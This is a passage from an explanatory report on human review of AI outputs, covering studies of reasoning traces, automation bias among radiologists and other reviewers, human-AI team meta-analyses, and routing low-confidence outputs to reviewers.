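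The participants' ratings are better evidence that the traces persuaded people. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged only 55.8% of answers correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. People seem to have taken a trace that made sense to them as a sign that the answer was right, which was a poor guide because half the answers were wrong.

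The trace's effect also depended on what people already knew. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. The second group was small, so the drop may be due to chance, but a long trace may also lead some people to doubt what they know.

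### Arguments on both sides

For the group that saw arguments on both sides, a second model wrote cases for and against R1's answer. Palod and colleagues compare this with peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides whether to accept it. A reader who sees only a supporting argument is given a reason to accept the answer whether or not it is right. Adding an objection gives her something specific to weigh, and the objection is probably stronger when the answer is wrong.

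People who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues say only this format did both, but in their own figures the summary did too, by smaller margins. The difference in wrong answers accepted was about seven in 100, which could be due to chance.

Overall accuracy was the same with both sides as with the trace (60.4%), but the mistakes were different. Suppose people judged 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, at the rates in the table:

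| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 356 |
| Reasoning trace | 46 | 225 |
| Arguments for and against | 53 | 291 |

People shown arguments on both sides would catch seven more errors than people shown the trace, but would also raise 66 more false alarms. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm a missed error does and on what people do with the right answers they doubt. The real numbers would differ, because people who knew the model was usually right would probably doubt it less often.

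### Experts and wrong diagnoses

Professionals should be better than high school graduates at finding a flaw in the reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

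Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. In their study, radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but that difference combines the benefit of receiving a diagnosis with any benefit of seeing the reasoning. They were 7.2 points more accurate than the group that received a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

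Part of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and 75% when it didn't, a difference of one case in 20. If the better advice on that one case changed every radiologist's diagnosis from wrong to right, the group's accuracy would rise by 5 percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain-of-thought group still did better. But when they kept only the cases where the model's output was correct in every form or wrong in every form, the chain of thought had no significant effect, with radiologists scoring 94.0% with it and 89.6% with the standard output.

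They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI made the most difference. It is also a weak test because, judging from the reported percentages, it appears to include only eight cases. And since radiologists with AI got around 90% or more of them right, the model was probably right in most of them, so these cases provide little evidence about whether reasoning helps people catch errors.

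A more informative measure is how often radiologists followed wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the chain of thought and 30.6% with the standard output. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was flawed, they accepted the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with the chain of thought and 81.2% with the standard output. As with the high school graduates, seeing the reasoning seems to have made people more likely to accept right answers without helping them reject wrong ones.

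Even after rejecting a wrong diagnosis, a radiologist may not find the right one. The chain-of-thought group rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, yet Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. The group lost between 5 and 7 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting right diagnoses. Because it finished below the model's 80%, it must have gained less than that by correcting wrong ones, which means it corrected at most about 37% of them.

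Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses were much more likely to follow a wrong first choice. They followed it 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct and 80.0% when the explanation was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop considering anything else. Offering alternatives therefore may not have the same effect as arguing against the answer. The list justified each diagnosis, whereas the two-sided explanation also gave reasons to doubt the suggested diagnosis.

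### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

A better explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a radiology news article, describes an August 2026 study by Song and colleagues in *Radiology*. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers worked first alone and then with one of two models. GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o had to interpret the images itself and was right in 27%.

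Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject right suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. They multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of not accepting it) by an odds ratio of 1.71. If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, for example, this would raise the share to about 42%.

Expertise, by contrast, reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions. The odds ratio was 0.54, which would lower an acceptance rate of 30% to 19%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found an even larger difference between advanced and early-stage residents in a simulated breast imaging task. The odds ratio for following wrong advice was 0.09, which would lower the same 30% to about 4%.

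In one of Song and colleagues' cases, a 50-year-old woman had a mass on her chest wall. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted this wrong diagnosis. In another case, three of the five readers started with a wrong diagnosis. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5, and all five readers then got it right.

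Song and colleagues measured the quality of the rationales but didn't assign it at random. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to defend well, and readers might have accepted it even with a poor rationale. The odds ratio of 1.71 may therefore partly reflect how plausible the wrong diagnoses were.

### Missing steps and confident wording

Whether readers catch an error also depends on what kind it is. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a situation and a model's judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The model's reasoning appeared below and was either sound or contained one planted flaw. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error.

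| Reasoning shown | Share of participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Contained a contradiction | 69.0% |
| Contained an invented detail | 66.3% |
| Left out an important step | 39.4% |

Omissions were the hardest flaw to notice and the most common in practice. Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six models had written without any planted flaws and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of it.

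Readers may be better at noticing omissions when they know what should be there. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors, perhaps because they had a good idea of what a message to a patient should contain. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a missing step in a moral argument may seem too obvious to write down, so some participants may have noticed a gap without considering it an error.

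Wording also affected how often participants reported errors. Park and colleagues rewrote some of the reasoning with confident words such as "definitely" and "clear", and some with hedges such as "might" and "possibly". Participants reported an error 40.5% of the time when the wording was confident, 47.0% when it was neutral and 50.4% when it was hedged. These figures seem to include responses to sound reasoning, because the average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone is 58%. Some of the drop with confident wording may therefore reflect fewer false alarms.

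Participants rated their trust in the system at 2.70 out of 7 with both confident and neutral wording. An organisation that asked reviewers how much they trusted a model would therefore have missed that confident wording made them less critical.

Confidence can still be useful if it matches how often the model is right. In Song and colleagues' study, readers made better decisions when the model's confidence was high. Park and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so their participants could not use it to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

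### Formats that people like

People are poor judges of which format helps them find errors. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve maths, logic and factual questions in six formats. Participants looked for planted mistakes and later said which format they preferred.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarm rate | Planted mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
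| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Chain of thought chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

The most popular format was a plan followed by the solution, but participants located only 57.1% of the mistakes in it, compared with 95.5% in a plain chain of thought. When Lim and colleagues asked which format best supported critical evaluation, participants most often chose the series of smaller problems, which had the highest false alarm rate.

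Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the differences in false alarms are uncertain. The percentages could represent as few as two false alarms among 26 correct solutions for the plain chain of thought and five among 26 for the plan. The gap in locating mistakes is harder to explain by chance. But Lim and colleagues planted factual mistakes only in the template format and the series of smaller problems, so the mix of errors differed between formats.

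A format can also seem easier to check without improving people's judgements. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model solve school maths problems in steps that each repeated all the facts they relied on, so that a reader could check one step without looking back. The errors were the model's own. The 80 participants rated these solutions as easier to use and more useful than an ordinary chain of thought. But they judged 62% of them correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary version, a difference that could be due to chance. Repeating the facts made the solutions about three times as long, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

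Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, changed the layout of the reasoning but added little to its content. They gave 125 university students solutions to school maths problems, most with a planted error. Students did best with a diagram that linked each number to the calculation that produced it. With the diagram, they judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for plain text, and took no longer.

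Those accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%. But the diagram also raised the share of errors that students located from 66.1% to 85.2%, which they couldn't have achieved just by rejecting more solutions. Arithmetic mistakes are probably easier to find when readers can see which numbers went into each result without having to read much more text.

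### Tools that mark suspect steps

A trace from a reasoning model can be far longer than these school maths solutions. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users what made such traces hard to check. The users found the traces long and repetitive, and had trouble connecting conclusions to their supporting statements, especially where the model went back and corrected itself.

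Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag to narrow the search. It splits a trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then looks up factual claims on the web and translates logical steps into formulas for a program to check. Finally, it marks suspect sentences in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them.

In a test on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag marked 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. At those rates, if a trace had ten wrong sentences, the tool would mark eight of them along with about 18 correct ones. GPT-5, given a simple instruction to find the errors, would catch between six and seven, with only about nine false marks.

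The designers accepted false marks because a missed error may force the user to search the whole trace, while a false mark requires only one check. That is reasonable if people check each mark. But someone who reads only the red sentences will miss the one-fifth of errors that the tool didn't mark, and someone who believes every mark will reject many sound steps.

Two examples show what the tool can add. A mathematics student used it on a 97-step trace that ended in a wrong answer. She followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands column but never reduced the digit there. A machine learning student looked at a trace about a baseball statistic. The model had written "but I'm not sure" when it first recalled the figure, but later steps treated the figure as established, so someone who read only the final answer might have missed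 the caveat.

The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. But Chen and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors people caught. The results from Lim and colleagues and from Schröppel show why high ratings alone don't show that the tool works.

### Why the results differ

Whether readers could check a step without relying on the model explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study could redo a multiplication and see that it was wrong. Most of the participants in Palod and colleagues' study couldn't tell whether a formula applied to a difficult physics problem, so they could judge the trace only by how sensible it seemed.

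Radiologists fall somewhere in between. They can look at the scan to check whether a mass is where the model places it. But a step such as "this appearance suggests a sarcoma" is itself a diagnosis, and a radiologist can check it only by making the same judgement herself, which she could do without the explanation. This may be why the chain of thought did so little to stop the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study from following wrong advice.

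Even when a reader can check every step, doing so may take too long. Lim and colleagues also cite a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people verify an answer only when the effort is low enough. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, students took about 65 seconds to check a plain-text solution with four to seven steps, or roughly 9 to 16 seconds per step. At that pace, checking the 97-step trace would take 15 to 26 minutes. If the reviewer could solve the problem herself in ten minutes, she would do better to ignore the trace and compare her answer with the AI's.

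Finally, a reader can find an error in the reasoning only if it appears there. Lim et al. and Zhou et al. planted their mistakes in the visible steps, so a careful reader could always find them. In ordinary use, the reasoning may leave out the cause of a wrong answer. If a model suggests pneumonia because the doctor mentioned it first, its reasoning may list only symptoms the patient really has. A model that overlooks the penalty clause in a lease can still get every step about the notice period right.

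An invalid step can also lead to the right answer, as in Puduppully and colleagues' marsh problem. A reviewer who finds a bad step should work out the answer again before rejecting it, or she may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

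## How often do reviewers catch AI errors?

In experiments, reviewers have caught from a fifth to four-fifths of an AI's errors. They do best when the mistake is visible on the page, such as a miscopied number, and worst when spotting it takes expert judgement. They also reject or rewrite some good output. When the AI is better at the task than they are, this can lower accuracy more than their corrections raise it.

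### Automation bias and its causes

The usual explanation for missed errors is automation bias, which can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion or to miss something because the system didn't point it out. A doctor might treat a disease that the patient doesn't have, or overlook a second disease that the AI never mentioned. Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Crashes continued after autopilots were introduced, which *Black Box Warning*, a paper on AI in infectious disease medicine, attributes partly to complacency and to imperfect automated guidance that impaired people's decisions.

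One proposed reason reviewers miss errors is that approving an answer takes only a click, while checking it may mean opening a document, redoing a calculation and writing a correction. Another is that reviewers learn to trust the AI. A reviewer who has seen it get 200 answers right has good reason to expect the next one to be right too. This trust becomes a bias only when she has evidence of an error in front of her and doesn't use it.

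Reviewers may also check less carefully if they assume that the developer has tested the system or that a colleague will look at the output later. This cause has the least support here, because the experiments below did not test it. Finally, attention tends to fall when errors are rare and nearly every check ends in approval. That would fit the image-labelling experiment described earlier, in which people missed more targets when there were fewer to find.

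These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who approves a letter after two seconds might be saving effort, trusting the system, or tired.

### Checking figures in emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied effort, early experience and pay in one experiment. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The researchers wrote these statements themselves, imitating mistakes a real language model had made on the same task. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

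How often people caught a mistake depended heavily on its type, as Beck and colleagues reported in their 2025 preprint:

| Mistake in the AI's figure | How often participants caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| The right number for the wrong year or category of emissions | 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table. To find the third, they had to apply rules printed at the bottom of the screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company.

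A lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. One of the correct figures looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure.

Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, as the saved-effort explanation predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% without typing). The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to flag anything, but no worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones. In ordinary use, where most outputs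 are correct, the drop in false alarms could outweigh the extra missed errors.

Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had completed a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, but among them, attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. They may have differed from the others in ways that Beck and colleagues didn't measure.

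Sceptics may not be the best reviewers of a model that is rarely wrong. Suspicion helps when four figures in seven are wrong, but with a good model, sceptics' extra false alarms could spoil more answers than their extra catches correct, as in the break-even example from the first section.

Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference. Half of the participants could earn £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. People may also have been trying hard already, since the errors they most often missed required knowledge that many of them lacked.

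It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Three examples were apparently too few to change how much people trusted the AI, although months of good performance might.

### When doctors receive wrong advice

Professional experience helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard breast imaging scale. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in it. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

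| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column combines the other two, weighted for 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The suggestions alone were wrong 30% of the time, and only the most experienced radiologists did better, though only slightly. The others accepted most of the errors and also replaced about a fifth of the right suggestions with wrong answers. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would be unusual in a clinic, so these rates are not a forecast for everyday practice.

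*Black Box Warning* cites a study with a higher catch rate. Clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the wrong diagnosis led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Even doctors with training in AI are vulnerable to its errors. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received recommendations without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

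| | Error-free advice | Errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis as first choice | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences averaged 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points over all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap in correct first choices would be about 29 points in those cases. Consulting the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group did so.

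The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial also can't show how much the course helped.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. Their choices showed little bias without recommendations, but they followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time. Reviewers may find this kind of error particularly hard to see because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own and the bias appears only across many.

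### When a working system starts to fail

An organisation may also count on its reviewers to notice when a previously reliable system stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that the researchers said was 96% accurate. But the researchers had set its suggestions to be 90% correct in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and 0% in the last ten.

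Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors there, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Even in the first block, when the AI was working well, participants' final answers contained almost two mistakes in ten recordings, while the AI's suggestions contained one. Participants must therefore have overturned at least 10% of the AI's correct suggestions, or about 21% if they always caught its mistake. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than participants were when judging the recordings without it.

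Schlicker and colleagues expected people to resist wrong suggestions better if they had already committed to an answer. Half of the participants therefore classified each recording on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. The accuracy of their unassisted answers stayed about the same from the first block to the last. But after seeing the suggestions in the last block, they scored only 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the suggestion first.

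The AI was always wrong in that block, so its answer differed from these participants' answers only when they were right. Every time they switched to its answer, they made a mistake.

Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so a gap of that size in a single block could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that judging first did not help in this experiment. Judging first has seemed to help elsewhere. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

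After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. The participants who judged first also became less confident in their initial answers, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves more than the AI.

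The conditions were artificial. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and the AI got worse over just 40 recordings, which always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had failed. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the final drop came from the wrong suggestions and how much from the mismatched pictures. A real fault might develop more slowly or be more subtle, and a busy doctor would have less time to notice it.

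### When reviewers make good work worse

The first heart-sound block is one example of reviewers making good output worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found what looks like the same problem in office work. More than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts completed tasks such as evaluating a supplier's contract or revising a financial report. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay.

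Merali also graded answers that the models produced on their own. For tasks that involved only analysis and writing, the average grades were roughly as follows:

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| Professionals using a model | 4.3 |

People who used the weaker models produced better work than they or the model would have alone. But people who used the strongest models got about the same grades as people who used the weakest, well below what the strongest models got alone. Merali concludes that people could improve work that was only slightly better than their own, but made much better work worse, bringing it closer to their own level.

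However, participants could use a chatbot as they liked and weren't given a finished draft to review, so some may never have asked for a complete answer. Part of the lost quality could therefore come from how people prompted the models. Still, someone who gave one of the strongest models the whole task and submitted its answer unchanged would usually have earned the bonus.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a similar result from a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning. Physicians scored 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study also did worse than GPT-4 alone.

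One reason may be distrust. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies of this tendency have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, even though a doctor and an AI can make the same mistake.

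The same group of reviewers can show both automation bias and distrust of the AI. In the mammogram study, the less experienced radiologists accepted at least three-quarters of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones. Telling them to trust the AI less might have led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but they would probably also have rejected more right ones.

Reviewers' standards can also shift depending on who they think gave the advice. *Humans Monitoring AI*, which Parker (2026) wrote for a news site, describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which education experts reviewed recommended grades for students' work. The recommendations were identical, but some experts believed they came from an AI and others believed they came from a human grader. When a grade seemed too harsh, experts raised it more if they thought an AI had given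 it.

Parker reports a 22% larger "equity gap" among the experts who thought they were supervising an AI, but explains the gap in two different ways, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. The larger corrections weren't necessarily worse, since the recommended grades may have been too harsh. But the two groups corrected identical advice by different amounts, so they can't both have been right.

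### Why a person and an AI can do worse than one of them alone

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, a doctor gets 80 right, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 72 cases and both wrong on 2. They will disagree on the other 26, with the AI right on 18 and the doctor on 8.

If the doctor could always tell which of them was right, she would get 98 right. If she could never tell, and sided with the AI in 70% of their disagreements, she would get 87 right (72 + 12.6 + 2.4), which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, she would have to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (69%) correctly. If the AI were right 98% of the time, she would have to settle more than 92% correctly.

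Large reviews of experiments have found the same pattern. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same for 420 papers on generative AI. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. If test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.35 would mean an average score 3.5 points lower.

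| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A trial that compares people working with AI only to people working without it would therefore tend to make the combination look good. Most of the studies made only that comparison. Of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis, 171 included a measurement of the AI alone.

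Results also varied widely around the average. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in the 2024 analysis, the person and AI together did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This is probably because people who are better at a task are also better at recognising the AI's errors. The heart-sound trial was an exception, since participants did worse with a failing AI than without it, perhaps because they believed it was 96% accurate.

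According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found losses when people made decisions and gains when they created content. Accepting or rejecting an AI's answer is a decision, so the losses are probably more relevant to review. The newer analysis makes it less likely that the problem was fading, which had seemed possible because the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

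These averages need some caution. The experiments cover many ways of working with AI, and their results varied widely, so the average of −0.35 doesn't predict the effect of any particular review process. Part of the loss may come from comparing each human-AI pair with "the better of the two". When the person and the AI are about equally good, one will score higher by luck, which makes the pair look worse. In the newer analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

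A fixed rule can sometimes combine human and AI judgements better than a person does. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) notes that studies have often found gains from statistically combining independent judgements from the two. When the doctor and the AI disagree, a rule could use their past records on similar cases to decide which to follow. The losses arise when people see the AI's answer and must decide for themselves how much weight to give it.

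*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* also asks whether people would do better if experiments gave them more chances to learn from results. Feedback might teach reviewers when to overrule the AI, but it isn't always enough. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see that these patients recovered no more often than the others. Most still treated them more often and judged the treatment more effective for them, including in the experiment where it had no effect on anyone.

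## Which design choices make review catch more?

Reviewers find more errors per check when they check the outputs the model is least confident about, but then they don't see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. In one trial, doctors did better when each AI recommendation came with a reliability rating. Asking reviewers to form their own view before seeing the AI's has helped in some experiments and not in others.

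### Which outputs go to a person

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each has a confidence score. The 200 with the lowest scores contain 30 of the errors. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors she sees would find 35 by checking everything, or one for every 29 outputs. If she checked only the 200 lowest-scoring outputs, she would find 21, or about one for every ten. A random 200 would contain about ten errors, and she would find about seven.

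Routing by confidence also means she checks fewer right answers, so she has fewer chances to make them wrong. Suppose she wrongly flags 3% of the right answers she checks and changes half of those to wrong ones, like the illustrative reviewer in the first section. Checking only the 200 would then leave about 32 wrong answers, while checking everything would take five times the work and leave about 29.

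However careful she is, she can't catch the 20 errors among the 800 outputs she never sees. Checking a random 50 of those outputs would turn up only about one of the errors.

Routing can also save little work even when its reported accuracy is high. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a system that predicted the outcomes of 1,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights, settled the clear ones and left the rest for a lawyer. The best version was right on 96.8% of the cases it settled, and 96.3% of its potential errors went to a lawyer. But its errors on settled cases made up 0.5% of all cases, which, at an error rate of 3.2%, implies that it settled only about 16% of them. The lawyer would still have to read the other 84%, and might not correct every error. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, had language models score only 200 of the cases, so the result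 is weak evidence of how good their confidence scores are.

### How well confidence tracks correctness

Routing works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The example above needs an AUROC of at least about 0.71.

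A model can be overconfident and still rank its answers well. If it gave every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 95%, routing only the 95% answers to reviewers would send them every error and no right answers. But a fixed rule that released everything above 90% without review would let every error through. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. When models guessed a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. Across all versions of that task, reasoning models' confidence was close to their accuracy (53.5% and 54.2%), while other models were overconfident (66.5% and 52.8%).

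Answers given the same probability can have very different error rates in different models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models that give a probability for their answers. Their AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, one model got 15 of 877 wrong (1.7%) and another got 96 of 752 wrong (12.8%).

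Confidence scores can also work in one subject and fail in another. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models, reports an AUROC of 0.712 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a broad set of exam questions. The model's AUROC was 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485 in natural science, no better than chance. An organisation therefore needs to test a model's confidence scores on its own kind of work before using them to decide which outputs people review.

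How the organisation gets the score matters too. The simplest way is to ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to give a user the answer or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models tested without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities the models assigned to the answer tokens. On one test, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 for more than 98% of questions, so the score couldn't be used to rank most of its answers. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so their users have to rely on stated confidence or on agreement between repeated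 answers.

Stronger models may do better. GPT-5 reached 0.919 in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), but it made fewer than ten mistakes on that test, so the figure is very uncertain. A model can also make routing easier by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a hallucination rate of only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of factual knowledge. The highest accuracy on that test was 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2, so even the most accurate model should decline to answer many of the questions.

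Developers can train models to give better confidence scores. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's remaining errors had low confidence after such training, so routing low-confidence answers to reviewers would send them most of the errors. But the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of question. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. The models' confidence tracked how often they were right on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that makes the same mistake every time would therefore still report high confidence.

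### Dividing cases between the person and the AI

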